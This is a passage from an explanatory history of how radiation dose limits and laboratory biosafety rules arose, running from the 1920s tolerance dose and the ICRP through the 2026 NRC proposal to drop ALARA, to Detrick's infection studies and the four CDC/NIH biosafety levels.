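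Mutscheller's reasoning had obvious weaknesses. His factor of ten was a round number, and he had seen only a few people, all well enough to be at work. Anyone whom radiation had made seriously ill would probably have left. He also looked for visible injury, although fatal skin cancers took decades to develop.

Two other proposals from the 1920s were very close to his. Sievert suggested a tenth of an erythema dose a year. In Britain, A. E. Barclay and Sydney Cox studied a worker who had apparently stayed well for six years, and divided that person's estimated daily exposure by 25. All three figures come to about 0.0003 of an erythema dose a day. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers all chose their own safety factors and relied on the absence of visible injury.

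Physicists measured the erythema dose at about 600 röntgens (r). A hundredth of that was 6 r, which over 30 days came to 0.2 r a day. The National Academies Press history says the concept of a tolerance dose was adopted in about 1931. At its Zurich meeting in 1934, the international committee recommended 0.2 r a day as the exposure to X-rays that a person in normal health could tolerate under satisfactory working conditions.

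The committee also gave the limit as a rate that an instrument could check on the spot. Spread over the 25,200 seconds of a seven-hour working day, 0.2 r is about 0.000008 r a second, which the committee rounded to 0.00001. A worker with a five-day week and a month's holiday works about 240 days a year, so the limit allowed 48 r a year. That is roughly 500 millisieverts (mSv), 25 times the average limit of 20 mSv a year that the ICRP now recommends for workers.

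The limit of 0.2 r per working day was good enough for its original purpose. A worker at the limit would have needed more than a century to accumulate a dose that causes lasting skin damage in half of those exposed. The limit gave much less protection against cancer. On the ICRP's current risk figures, ten years at the full tolerance dose would roughly double a person's 25% chance of dying of cancer. Few people can have received that dose every working day, but the limit allowed it.

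In 1936 the American committee halved the limit to 0.1 r a day. The evidence had hardly changed in two years, so the two limits probably reflect different judgements about how much safety margin to leave.

### Three one-day meetings and a war

The ICRP now influences radiation law in much of the world, but at first its members met for only one day at each radiology congress, in Paris in 1931, Zurich in 1934 and Chicago in 1937. According to the ICRP's list of its officers, the host country of each congress supplied the chairman, who served only while the congress lasted, and the secretary carried on the work in between. The ICRP's own pages are inconsistent about whether Taylor was secretary from 1937 or only in 1950.

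The committee nearly came under government control at the Zurich meeting. The Swiss hosts insisted that four of the eleven participants be Swiss, and the German authorities replaced the German member, who was Jewish. In response, the committee adopted new rules that gave it full control over its future membership. This protected it from governments that wanted to choose its experts, but left it answerable to hardly anyone except the radiology congress.

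The next congress was cancelled because of the war. When radiologists met again, in London in 1950, Taylor acted as secretary and Sievert was still a member. The committee changed its structure and took the name International Commission on Radiological Protection. The ICRP says it did this to take better account of radiation outside medicine. Reactors and weapons plants now employed thousands of people whom no congress of radiologists represented. The ICRP's 1950 recommendations reflect this, adding sections on neutrons and on radioactive material inside the body to the old ones on X-ray rooms and electrical safety.

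From 1953 the chairman served continuously. The organisation received a grant from the Ford Foundation in 1960, and in 1962 F. David Sowby became its first full-time, paid scientific secretary. For most of the 34 years before his appointment, it had relied on part-time work by people employed elsewhere.

The committee lasted partly because it cost so little. The congresses took place anyway, and national laboratories paid Kaye and Taylor. Another reason was that the recommendations made in Stockholm in 1928 were valid only until the next congress, in 1931, so the committee had a reason to meet again and a fixed date for revising them.

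### How advice became law in the United States

The Stockholm congress wanted each country to organise its own protection work. American radiologists already had several committees, each attached to a different society, but none had dealt with the whole problem. In 1929 Taylor merged their work into the Advisory Committee on X-ray and Radium Protection. Its members represented the radiological societies, the American Medical Association and the manufacturers. One of the two manufacturers' representatives was William Coolidge, who had invented the powerful tube of 1913. The Bureau of Standards had already described how such a committee would take questions from Americans and pass any it could not settle to the international committee.

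The committee had no government authority, but Taylor's employer, the Bureau of Standards, printed its advice as official handbooks. One handbook, published by the Bureau's parent department, the U.S. Department of Commerce, repeats the lead thicknesses recommended in Stockholm in 1928 and extends them to more powerful machines, with 15 millimetres at 400 kilovolts. It also covers practical failures missing from the Stockholm recommendations, such as nail holes in the lead. Hospitals could legally ignore the handbook, but an architect designing an X-ray room could use its table and probably had no other source to consult.

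The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the war, was the first to apply the committee's limit of 0.1 r a day to a very large workforce. After the war the committee took in more organisations and became the National Committee on Radiation Protection, with ten subcommittees for particular fields. The main committee had to approve their reports before publication.

States then began to turn the advice into law. In 1949 California consulted the committee about rules to protect workers. According to the National Academies Press history, the committee seemed to worry mainly that separate state rules would disrupt national uniformity. State health departments later based most of their radiation codes on its recommendations. From 1962 they could also copy a set of model regulations, which most state and local programmes still follow. The federal government licensed reactor-made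 materials separately, but from 1959 it could hand much of that work to states whose programmes it judged adequate. In 1962 Kentucky became the first state to take on this work.

At each of these steps, officials who needed a dose limit found one that respected specialists had already published. The specialists had no power to enforce their limits, but for about twenty years almost nobody else had published any. Other countries adopted the ICRP's recommendations in a similar way. This process also let governments make the final decision about which parts of the advice to keep.

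### From tolerance to permissible risk

Dose limits for workers fell by a factor of 25 between 1934 and 1990. The last column below gives each limit as a rough annual dose.

| Year | Body | Limit for workers | Roughly, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | International committee | 0.2 r a day | 500 mSv |
| 1936 | US advisory committee | 0.1 r a day | 250 mSv |
| 1950 | ICRP | 0.3 r a week, measured in air | 150 mSv |
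| 1958 | ICRP | 5 rem a year on average over a career | 50 mSv |
| 1990 | ICRP | 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, at most 50 in any one | 20 mSv |

In 1950 the ICRP listed leukaemia, malignant tumours and genetic damage among the effects to guard against, whereas the concern in 1928 had been injuries to the skin and blood. It also advised people to keep their exposure as low as possible, which implied that doses below the limit might also be harmful. Under the 1958 limit, a worker's total dose in rem (1 rem is 10 mSv) could not exceed five times the number of years since the age of 18, so a 30-year-old could have received at most 60 rem, or 600 mSv. Fear of inherited damage was an important reason for the 1958 reduction. The 1990 reduction followed new analyses of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which had raised the estimated risk of cancer.

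The terminology changed along with the limits. In 1954 the US committee replaced "tolerance dose" with "maximum permissible dose" and adopted the linear no-threshold model (LNT), in which risk is proportional to dose, as its guiding philosophy. A worker below the limit had been considered safe, but was now understood to run a small risk that experts judged acceptable, a judgment that depends as much on values as on biology. The ICRP made this explicit in 1977 when, according to the National Academies Press history, it recommended basing standards on acceptable health risks rather than arbitrary limits.

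### The dispute over low doses

If every dose carries some risk, people who are already below the limit would still benefit from a lower dose. Regulators therefore also require employers to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which means reducing them below the limit until further reductions would cost more than they are worth.

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider the LNT model and the ALARA principle and to consider fixed limits instead. The American Institute of Physics reports that the order called the models scientifically unsound and their results irrational, on the ground that nuclear plants had to protect people against radiation below natural levels. That complaint is weaker than it sounds if LNT is right, because the limits apply to dose on top of the natural background, and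 an extra millisievert would add the same risk whatever a person already receives from rocks and cosmic rays. The order has a much better case if LNT is wrong at low doses, and the evidence below 100 mSv is unclear.

About two months later, Idaho National Laboratory argued in a report for abolishing ALARA and raising the dose limits for workers and the public, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*. On 1 July 2026, the NRC announced a proposal to drop ALARA but keep the existing limits (NRC, 2026). The US limit for workers is 50 mSv a year, which equals the average limit the ICRP set in 1958 and is two and a half times its present one.

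According to AIP, the NRC also kept LNT, the model that the president had asked it to reconsider, but National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) adds that the proposal narrows its use. The agency wants to replace ALARA with a "graded approach", which McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026) describes as a set of required actions that become stricter as the potential dose to workers approaches the limit. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told reporters that the agency was removing ambiguity without lowering safety standards. He expected little change at existing large reactors but thought clearer requirements could help companies designing smaller ones move faster. The administration wants to quadruple nuclear power production, partly to supply data centres for artificial intelligence.

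Suppose a plant could cut the radiation dose to each of 1,000 workers by one millisievert a year. On the ICRP's figures, that would prevent about one cancer death every twenty years. Whether the plant should spend $100,000 or $10 million a year on it depends on what "reasonably" means, and an inspector and a plant manager may well disagree.

The critics also have a strong argument, based on the model the NRC has kept. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* points out that the agency confirmed the science behind LNT while removing the principle based on it. A worker who received 50 mSv every year for 40 years would stay within the law and, on the ICRP's figures, add about ten percentage points to her risk of fatal cancer. Under ALARA, her employer must justify doses anywhere near that. Without it, she would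 depend on the graded requirements and her employer's habits. The NRC relies on industry practice and the remaining standards, and it says the limits are well below the levels associated with health effects, a defence that fits a threshold model better than LNT.

The deadline for public comments was 31 August 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. On 27 August, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that the agency was still preparing the change. The Energy Department, which runs its own nuclear sites, had already stopped using ALARA by July. The ICRP still recommends the principle but has no vote in either decision.

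## How did laboratory infections create a biosafety profession?

Microbiologists were catching the diseases they studied a decade before anyone had an X-ray burn. Laboratory workers caught typhoid in 1885, brucellosis (a bacterial disease of livestock that gives people a recurring fever) in 1887 and tetanus in 1893. By 1915 German authors were publishing collections of cases. But Wilhelmsen and Hawley, in the army textbook chapter *Biosafety*, date biosafety as a separate discipline only from the 1940s. They place its origin at Camp Detrick in Maryland, where the US Army was developing biological weapons. The delay from the first infections was about twice as long as the one between the first X-ray burns and the British committee of 1921.

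### The careless worker

In 1941 Meyer and Eddie published a survey of 74 brucellosis infections from American laboratories. According to the National Research Council's summary, they concluded that handling cultures or breathing in contaminated dust was "eminently dangerous", but also attributed some of the cases to carelessness or poor technique. More careful workers could prevent infections caused by carelessness, but even careful workers could breathe in contaminated dust.

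Carelessness probably seemed the natural explanation because the accidents people could trace were usually somebody's slip. In a later and much larger survey, most of the traced accidents involved mouth pipetting or a needle and syringe. A worker who sucked typhoid culture into his mouth would recognize his mistake. Colleagues who had seen one or two such cases could easily assume that the other infections came from slips nobody had admitted. Each laboratory also knew mainly about its own few cases, since most infections were never published. X-ray operators had reasoned about burns in much the same way.

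### Counting the infections

In 1949 two American microbiologists, Sulkin and Pike, summarised 222 laboratory infections with viruses, at least a third of which probably came from infected animals or tissues. The next year they sent a questionnaire to 5,000 laboratories in the United States, including those of hospitals, health departments, medical and veterinary schools and manufacturers. Just over half replied. The answers, published in 1951, brought the count to 1,342 infections, only a third of which had already appeared in the literature. Pike kept adding cases, including some from other countries, and had 3,921 by 1976.

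G. Briggs Phillips, who worked at Detrick, made a separate survey covering about ten years at 102 laboratories in 18 countries. He and his colleague Jemski reported it in 1963 in *Biological Safety in the Animal Laboratory*.

| Survey | Infections | Deaths | Traced to a known accident or cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulkin and Pike, 1949 (viruses only) | 222 | 21 | 12% |
| Sulkin and Pike, 1951 | 1,342 | 39 | 16% |
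| Phillips, completed 1960 | 426 | 17 | 14% |
| Pike, 1976 (running total) | 3,921 | 164 | under 20% |

These are totals rather than rates because nobody knew how many people had been at risk, and they are too low. Of Phillips's 102 laboratories, 73 kept no written record of infections and 92 kept none of accidents. The last column is more reliable than the others, although Pike's running total includes the earlier cases and so adds less new evidence than it seems to. Phillips asked different laboratories, mostly in other countries, and still found a known cause for only about one infection in seven.

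### Why suspicion fell on the air

More than four in five laboratory infections could not be traced to a known accident. Inhalation was the obvious suspected cause, because people don't notice breathing in fine droplets.

Outbreaks also suggested that laboratory workers were being infected through the air. *Assessing the evidence for effective biosafety risk management in Coxiella burnetii research* describes one at the National Institutes of Health in 1940, when 15 of the 153 people who worked in one building developed signs of Q fever pneumonia within 54 days. Contaminated air could explain all 15 cases, which were unlikely to have come from separate accidents in so short a time.

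This was reasoning by elimination, and workers might instead have forgotten their accidents or hidden them. Detrick was well placed to check, because its safety staff could question people at the bench. According to Wedum's *Laboratory Safety in Research With Infectious Aerosols* (1964), they investigated 90 illnesses from 1953 to 1957 as thoroughly as they could and found no cause for at least 65% of them. Fear of punishment is an unlikely explanation, since staff knew that reporting an exposure would never count against them. The investigators were not incompetent either. Phillips and Jemski point out that the investigators at Detrick could always explain a mechanical or chemical injury that caused lost working time.

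Wedum also reviewed 51 infections among people researching airborne microbes at Detrick between 1948 and 1959. The cause of 28 was unknown. The most common known cause was removing items from a chamber of infectious mist before the air was safe, which accounted for seven cases. Four people had stuck themselves with a needle or broken glass. Others fell ill after a balloon burst, a rubber glove leaked or somebody turned off a cabinet's ventilation. By his account, only seven of the 51 infections came from breaking laboratory rules. Some of the 28 unexplained cases may also have involved broken rules, but carelessness was a poor general explanation.

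### Measuring what ordinary work releases

Arnold Wedum, who held doctorates in medicine and science, directed industrial health and safety at Camp Detrick, which the army renamed Fort Detrick in 1956. By 1955 his division had 25 to 30 people. In *A History of the American Biological Safety Association*, Barbeito and Kruse, who both worked at Detrick, call it the largest biological safety group anyone had assembled. Detrick needed such a group because its staff grew bacteria in vessels of up to 10,000 litres and sprayed microbes into a million-litre steel tank they called the 8-Ball.

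Since the investigations could not find the accidents, Wedum's staff studied routine work in which nothing went wrong. Reitman and Wedum describe the method in *Microbiological Safety* (1956). The staff surrounded the bench with samplers, each of which drew a cubic foot of air a minute through 340 small holes onto a dish of nutrient jelly. Someone then did an ordinary job, such as pipetting or opening a tube, with harmless microbes in place of dangerous ones. The staff often used a bacterium whose red pigment made it easy to identify. A day or two later they counted the colonies on the dishes.

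Many jobs gave less than one colony of bacteria on average, but filing and snapping the tip off a single tube of freeze-dried culture gave an average of 86. Lifting the lid off a blender straight after mixing gave too many to count. When an ampoule of freeze-dried culture broke on the floor, the air gave about 2,000 colonies in the first ten minutes and still gave about 700 in ten minutes nearly an hour later.

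Some of the remedies were simple. Wrapping the tube in alcohol-soaked cotton before breaking it cut the average from 86 colonies to well under one, and waiting an hour before opening the blender cut the number from too many to count to about eight.

Whether such numbers could make anyone ill depended on the microbe. Wedum cites experiments in which about ten of the bacteria that cause tularemia or Q fever infected most unvaccinated male volunteers. Opening one tube could release enough to infect someone with either disease. The comparison is rough because the ring of samplers drew in far more air than a person at the bench would breathe, but each sampler also missed many of the bacteria that passed through it. Phillips and Jemski admit that the experiments only suggest how people might catch an infection. In 1989 the National Research Council still called inhalation a plausible but unconfirmed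 source for most of Pike's cases.

One accident linked the counts more closely to actual illness. Someone at Detrick dropped glass dishes of tularemia culture, and five people became infected, three of them without symptoms. Barbeito and a colleague re-enacted the accident with 20 dishes of a harmless bacterium and recovered it from the air of a hallway 70 feet away. Spraying disinfectant on the broken glass threw more bacteria into the air. Detrick therefore switched to plastic dishes, which released fewer bacteria when they fell, and began flooding spills with disinfectant and covering them with soaked towels.

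Wedum's approach also depended on finding mild infections that a worker might take for a cold. He recommended free medical care with no loss of pay or holiday, because otherwise people would not bother to report a cough. He thought it was good policy to treat every illness in an exposed worker as occupational until a doctor proved otherwise. This could save the life of a worker with pneumonic plague, because a day's delay in treatment was often fatal. He also wanted regular blood tests, which can reveal an infection that caused no symptoms.

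### The cabinet

Reitman and Wedum wrote that a technician's most important source of infection was "within 12 inches of his nose." The best place for a barrier was therefore between the nose and the work. A safety cabinet is a ventilated box with a window. In the simplest type (Class I), the worker reaches in through an open front while a fan draws room air inward past the arms to keep droplets from drifting out. A filter or a furnace then cleans the exhaust air. Wedum recommended an inward flow of 50 to 100 feet a minute. The second part of *A History of the American Biological Safety Association*, by Kruse and Barbeito, describes later tests at Detrick, which showed that at least 75 feet a minute was necessary and that a person walking past or opening a door could let bacteria escape.

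A Class III cabinet is gastight, and the worker reaches in through rubber gloves sealed into its wall. Detrick installed a two-storey system of these cabinets, with built-in incubators and refrigerators, and called it the "Cabinet of the Future". It had to pass an extremely strict leak test, which was often difficult. Moving animals between the floors took a long time, and the gloves tended to leak near the cuff.

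The later Class II cabinet also has an open front, but it blows filtered air down over the work to keep stray microbes out of the culture. The first prototype Detrick received, from the Baker Company in the 1960s, needed extensive changes before it passed the safety staff's tests.

Some of this came from outside Detrick. Reitman and Wedum cite articles on protective cabinets from civilian medical journals of 1945 and 1946. The filters came from elsewhere in the military. In the early 1940s army chemists studied paper from captured German gas masks, and the Atomic Energy Commission later adopted filters of that type to trap radioactive dust. High-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filters, which developed from these, must stop at least 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres across, the size they catch least well.

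Airflow through the building also mattered, though it was secondary for protecting staff. When the equipment that sterilised Detrick's general exhaust air was out of order for weeks or months, no laboratory worker or passer-by fell ill as long as the cabinets' exhaust was still being treated. Reitman and Wedum concluded that treating the rest of the air was sometimes necessary mainly for legal reasons or public relations. Building airflow mattered more with animal viruses. At the Agriculture Department's laboratory on Plum Island, New York, foot-and-mouth virus travelled on air currents and infected cattle in another part of the building. Staff there had to keep neighbouring zones at different air pressures to stop air from carrying the virus between them.

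It is hard to tell how much the cabinets helped. In 1960 Detrick's safety staff credited a significant fall in illnesses to better experimental vaccines. According to an earlier analysis by Wedum, cited by Phillips and Jemski, cabinets and ventilated cages reduced accidents and illness until the rates levelled off. Wedum thought further progress would depend on how people behaved.

### Wedum's indicators of risk

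Radiation experts of the time set a dose that a worker could receive, but biosafety had no equivalent limit. Phillips and Jemski explain that nobody could determine an allowable level of contamination with a microbe, so the usual practice was to aim for none. However, a laboratory that handled every microbe as carefully as plague would get little done, so directors needed a way to decide where to require the strictest precautions.

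In 1966 Wedum offered four indicators of risk:

- the number of laboratory infections the microbe had already caused
- the dose that infects a human being
- whether healthy animals caught the disease from infected ones caged with or near them
- whether infected animals passed the microbe in their urine or faeces

The version published in 1969 covered 130 organisms or diseases and drew on 530 references. The first indicator based a safety rule directly on colleagues' illnesses. According to the National Research Council, a laboratory worker's illness was the first confirmation that some viruses carried by insects and ticks could cause human disease.

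The first indicator can make a dangerous microbe look safer than it is if few people study it, because it will have caused few laboratory infections. The dose needed to infect a person was unknown for many organisms, and Wedum provisionally assumed it was about the same as for animals.

Risk also depended on the job and the worker. In 1964 Wedum published a table of about 40 entries that showed when a safety cabinet was mandatory, strongly advised or optional, with separate columns for experiments that sprayed microbes into the air. Tularemia had two entries, the second for workers who had received a live vaccine. This kind of grading later contributed to the four biosafety levels.

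### Out of the secret programme

Detrick's safety research was never entirely secret. Anderson, Stein and colleagues (1952) published *Potential Infectious Hazards of Common Bacteriological Techniques* in the *Journal of Bacteriology*, where any microbiologist could read it. Two of the four researchers later wrote with Reitman, whose 1956 article with Wedum appeared in *Public Health Reports*. Readers could learn safe techniques, such as how to open a tube, without being told what the army intended to do with the contents.

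The meetings stayed closed to outsiders for longer. In April 1955, 14 people from the army's three biological warfare sites met at Detrick for the first Biological Safety Conference. Security officers approved the papers in advance, and every attendee needed a secret clearance. The idea for the conference came up at one of Wedum's weekly staff meetings, during a discussion of how to manage all the letters and telephone calls about safety between the three sites.

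The conferences included unclassified sessions from 1957, and the first outsider to join one was the safety director of an Agriculture Department animal laboratory. In 1964 the organisers dropped all classified material, and the federal government was clearing older safety studies for publication. CDC and the National Institutes of Health sent people for the first time that year. By 1966 universities, hospitals and companies were taking part, and the biohazard symbol, developed at Dow Chemical, went on display at Detrick.

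Detrick's methods also spread as its staff changed jobs. By 1971 Everett Hanel, who had spoken at the first conference, was presenting a programme to evaluate the safety of the National Cancer Institute's contractors. Phillips received a doctorate from New York University that Barbeito and Kruse call the first in microbiological safety. The University of North Carolina later started graduate degrees in the field.

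The 1980 conference appointed a steering committee, which included Kruse and Barbeito, to plan a formal organisation, according to the third part of their *A History of the American Biological Safety Association*. The American Biological Safety Association was founded in 1984, according to Virtual Biosecurity Center's *American Biological Safety Association (ABSA)*. Hanel was president at the time. The association took over the annual conference and started a journal. It could teach and make recommendations, but it had no authority over laboratories.

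### Who drove the change?

The army paid for the work at Detrick and could order people to follow the findings. Scientists and technicians suffered most of the infections. Wedum thought people who handled pure cultures fell ill more often than janitors, dishwashers and animal keepers. Nothing in the accounts of the early conferences suggests that infected staff demanded or ran a safety division, whereas Melville and Orton had helped run the British X-ray committee.

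Staff contributed by reporting their illnesses, and Reitman and Wedum found that a laboratory safety council improved cooperation and the exchange of ideas. But a passage in Wedum's 1964 article shows how unequal the arrangement could be. Before work began on a serious disease with no good vaccine or treatment, he wrote, there was no better test than having unvaccinated staff rehearse the procedures for a few weeks with live tularemia bacteria. Blood tests would show who had caught it, and an antibiotic would control the illness while leaving "a wholesome respect" for the hazard.

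The army had its own reasons to prevent infections. Phillips and Jemski recommend safety partly because it lets a laboratory work efficiently and without interruption. The droplets that infected technicians could also spread between caged animals and ruin an experiment, so even a director with little concern for his staff had reason to buy better cages. Outsiders had little reason to press for rules. CDC recorded 109 laboratory infections among its own staff from 1947 to 1973 and none among their families or other contacts.

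Civilian laboratories also had plenty of infections, and a few had protective cabinets by the mid-1940s, yet years later most of those in Phillips's survey were not recording their infections. Injury to insiders was therefore not enough to produce a safety programme. Detrick's employer was also growing dangerous microbes by the thousand litres, needed its specialists healthy, and was willing to pay a couple of dozen people to find out how they were being infected.

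The resulting profession consisted of safety officers, and the association represents their interests. Most of the people at risk belonged to other professions and did not always welcome safety advice. In 1971, many employees in cancer virus research thought the Class II cabinet was too restrictive. Albert Balows, president of the American Society for Microbiology, told the 1980 conference that many scientists' failure to follow microbiological safety practices was a pressing problem.

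## Where did the four biosafety levels come from, and what do they require?

Wedum's tables could guide a laboratory director at Detrick, but in the late 1960s American hospitals and universities had no common standard for the precautions each microbe required. By the mid-1980s they had the four biosafety levels, which the AI developer Anthropic later used as a model for its AI Safety Levels. Infections among laboratory staff were one reason for the levels, and fear of organisms that had never made anybody ill was another.

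### Ranking microbes by hazard

CDC says the biosafety level system began in the 1960s, when its staff and experts at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) started to grade work by the risk to laboratory workers. In 1969 CDC issued *Classification of Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard*, a booklet that sorted disease-causing microbes into four classes, and a revised edition followed in 1974.

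A hospital could now look up how dangerous a microbe was compared with others, but it could not find full instructions for handling it. According to the later biosafety manual, which the National Research Council reprinted, no single publication described the techniques and equipment for the whole range of American laboratory work. Even an up-to-date list of microbes also cannot classify those that nobody has discovered yet.

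### Marburg

In August 1967 workers at a vaccine manufacturer in Marburg, West Germany, came down with a fever that caused severe bleeding. Others fell ill in Frankfurt and Belgrade. All three sites had received African green monkeys from Uganda, and most of the first patients had handled the animals' blood, organs or cells. Thirty-one people became ill and seven died. The cause was a previously unknown virus, now called Marburg virus.

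The workers in Marburg were using monkey kidneys to make polio vaccine and did not think they were handling a dangerous virus, so even a complete list of known microbes would not have helped them. Only general precautions for handling animal tissue could have. The virus also spread to people who had never worked with the monkeys, including hospital staff. According to the National Research Council, one patient presumably infected his wife through sex two months after he left hospital.

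CDC's classification appeared two years after the Marburg outbreak, but the agency had been working on the system during the 1960s, and the outbreak may have had little to do with its origin. The outbreak probably mattered more for the strictest category. In 1969 another African virus, Lassa, infected two people at a Yale University laboratory and killed one. Yale stopped working with the live virus, and CDC took over the work. CDC opened its first laboratory of the strictest type in the 1970s, according to the timeline in the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Health and Safety Risks* (2010).

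Two CDC employees also died in 1977 of Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a bacterial disease that ticks normally carry. The National Research Council's timeline records that CDC established a biosafety office after deaths from this disease. The timeline gives only the order of events, but a safety office is an obvious response to the deaths of colleagues. CDC went on to write the biosafety manual with NIH, so the link between injury and institution is closer here than at Detrick.

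### Tumour viruses

Meanwhile, the National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, was paying for a large search for viruses that cause cancer in people. Its contractors grew viruses that caused tumours in animals, and nobody knew whether the viruses could also harm the staff.

In 1974 the institute published safety standards that divided tumour viruses into low, moderate and high risk, although nobody had identified a worker who had caught cancer from one. It could not sensibly wait for such a case, because a cancer caused by a virus, like one caused by radiation, might take decades to appear and be impossible to trace to its source.

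Emmett Barkley, who headed the institute's safety division, later became NIH's director of research safety. Wilhelmsen and Hawley credit him with an important role in designing the physical containment for recombinant DNA research. So when biologists began to worry about the new organisms this research might create, they already had methods for protecting people from known infections and suspected cancer viruses.

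### Asilomar and the fear of a new hazard

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues worried that the altered bacterium might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain recombinant DNA experiments until somebody had assessed the dangers.

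About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the containment matched the estimated risk, but that a few experiments should wait. NIH turned this principle into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set out four grades of physical containment, P1 to P4, from ordinary good practice to a sealed laboratory. For some experiments, they also required weakened bacteria that would be unlikely to survive if they escaped. In some cases, researchers could work in a less secure laboratory if they used a weaker strain.

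Asilomar complicates any account in which injuries to practitioners explain biosafety. Biosafety levels 1 to 4 parallel P1 to P4, so the idea of four matched grades of practices, equipment and building was already in official rules eight years before the manual, and those rules covered a hazard that had not hurt anyone.

Injury still explains much of what the grades contained, since the cabinets and the inward airflow came from laboratories where people had fallen ill. Biologists probably also found it easier to believe in an invisible new danger because known microbes had infected thousands of their colleagues. But scientists who did not want politicians to write the rules also had good reason to write some first. In July 1976, two weeks after NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT for several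 months.

### The manual of 1984

In 1979 Robert Pike, who had counted laboratory infections for three decades, concluded that the knowledge, techniques and equipment to prevent most of them already existed. Radiologists had been in much the same position in 1903, when good advice was in print but there was no agreed set of rules.

CDC and NIH published the first edition of *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* in 1984, according to CDC, or in 1983, according to the National Research Council's timeline. The manual kept the four-part format of the old CDC booklet. The important change was that each biosafety level described a way of working, which combined practices, equipment and building features. The manual recommended a level for a particular microbe in a particular kind of work, so the same microbe could need different levels in different rooms of one hospital.

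The table gives the main features of the levels in the version that the National Research Council reprinted in 1989.

| Level | Typical microbes | Where people do the work | Room or building |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | *Bacillus subtilis*, a bacterium not known to cause disease in healthy adults | Open bench | Ordinary room with a sink |
| BSL-2 | Hepatitis B virus, salmonella | Open bench, with a cabinet for jobs likely to produce infectious droplets | Ordinary room with limited access and a steam steriliser available |
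| BSL-3 | The bacteria that cause tuberculosis and Q fever | Cabinet for all infectious material | Two sets of doors, sealed windows, air drawn inward |
| BSL-4 | Lassa virus | Gastight cabinet, or an open-fronted cabinet and an air-fed suit | Separate building or isolated zone, with showers and treated exhaust air |

### What changes from one level to the next

BSL-1 suits a school or undergraduate teaching laboratory. Staff clean the work surfaces daily and after spills, wash their hands before leaving, and do not eat, smoke or put on make-up at the bench. They use mechanical pipettes. If the windows open, they need fly screens. Work with *Bacillus subtilis* needs little more than this, though microbes harmless to healthy adults can still infect the very young, the old and people with weak immune systems.

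At BSL-2, staff are trained to handle disease-causing microbes, and the director limits who may enter. If the microbe calls for special precautions such as vaccination, a sign on the door shows the biohazard symbol, the microbe's name and the responsible person's telephone number. Nobody may bend or resheathe a used needle, because workers can easily stab themselves doing either. Workers do grinding, blending, vigorous shaking and similar jobs in a cabinet, because these release the droplets that Wedum's staff had measured. After an obvious exposure, the worker reports to the director and gets medical attention. Laboratories may also store a blood sample from each worker so that a later test can show whether the worker has been exposed to something new.

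BSL-3 is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled. All work with infectious material takes place in a cabinet or similar enclosure. Laboratory clothing stays in the laboratory until it is decontaminated. Fans draw air in through the entrance, and staff must check that it flows inward. The 1989 edition allowed air from the room to be released outdoors unfiltered, well away from people and air intakes, but required HEPA filters for air from the cabinets. According to the National Research Council's 2010 report, the 2007 edition added that the airflow must not reverse if the system fails.

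The early manual also made an exception for laboratories without the special building features of BSL-3. They could do routine work, such as testing which drugs killed a bacterium, if they had BSL-2 facilities and strictly followed BSL-3 practices. This was consistent with the compilers' view that good technique was the most important part of containment. It was also practical, since many hospitals had to test for tuberculosis and could not rebuild.

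At BSL-4, workers change out of all their own clothes, including underwear, and into laboratory clothing when they enter, and they shower before they leave. Most use either a gastight cabinet or a one-piece suit with its own air supply. The pressure is higher inside the suit than in the room, so if the suit tears, air blows out. Equipment leaves through a steriliser with a door at each end, and live samples leave in two sealed containers through a tank of disinfectant or a similar barrier. The laboratory also tracks absences, because an absent worker may have caught an infection, and it has access to a place where doctors can isolate and treat infected workers.

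The requirements of the lower levels closely match the injuries recorded in the surveys, which included infections from mouth pipettes and needles and unexplained airborne infections. The match is weaker at the top levels, because a shower on the way out does little for someone who has already inhaled a virus, and filters on the building's exhaust protect people outside, whom laboratory infections had seldom reached. At the National Animal Disease Center, for example, 18 staff infections between 1960 and 1975 led to no cases among contacts. The National Research Council's reprint gives a few exceptions, such as two people who caught Q fever in the household of a scientist who studied that group of bacteria. The strictest precautions are therefore based less on the number of past injuries than on what could happen if a virus such as Lassa escaped.

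### Choosing a level for Q fever

*Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever, is a useful test of the system because some of its properties support a higher biosafety level and others a lower one. Wilhelmsen and Hawley say a laboratory should consider past laboratory infections, the death rate, the infectious dose, vaccines and treatment, spread from infected animals, how well the microbe survives, and the job itself.

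By one set of estimates, a single inhaled organism of the bacterium that causes Q fever may be enough to infect a person, compared with about 1,300 for anthrax and between 100 and 20,000 for plague. Exact human doses are impossible to give, and the experiments Wedum cited put the dose for Q fever nearer ten. A dropped tube can release far more organisms than that into the air. The bacterium also survives well outside the body, which helps explain how laundry workers caught Q fever from a laboratory's linen.

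Q fever also made 15 people ill in one NIH building in 1940, and the National Research Council lists another 55 infections at Detrick in the 1950s and 1960s.

However, untreated Q fever kills only 1% to 2.4% of patients. Antibiotics work against it, and people rarely pass it to one another, so an infected technician poses very little danger to her neighbours. The manual therefore recommends BSL-3, which protects workers from inhaling the bacterium but doesn't require the suits and showers of BSL-4.

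A disease's death rate does not determine its biosafety level by itself. Untreated cholera kills at least half its victims, yet the manual puts it at BSL-2. Infection takes about 100 million bacteria, which have to be swallowed, and someone who does not eat at the bench or pipette by mouth is unlikely to swallow that many.

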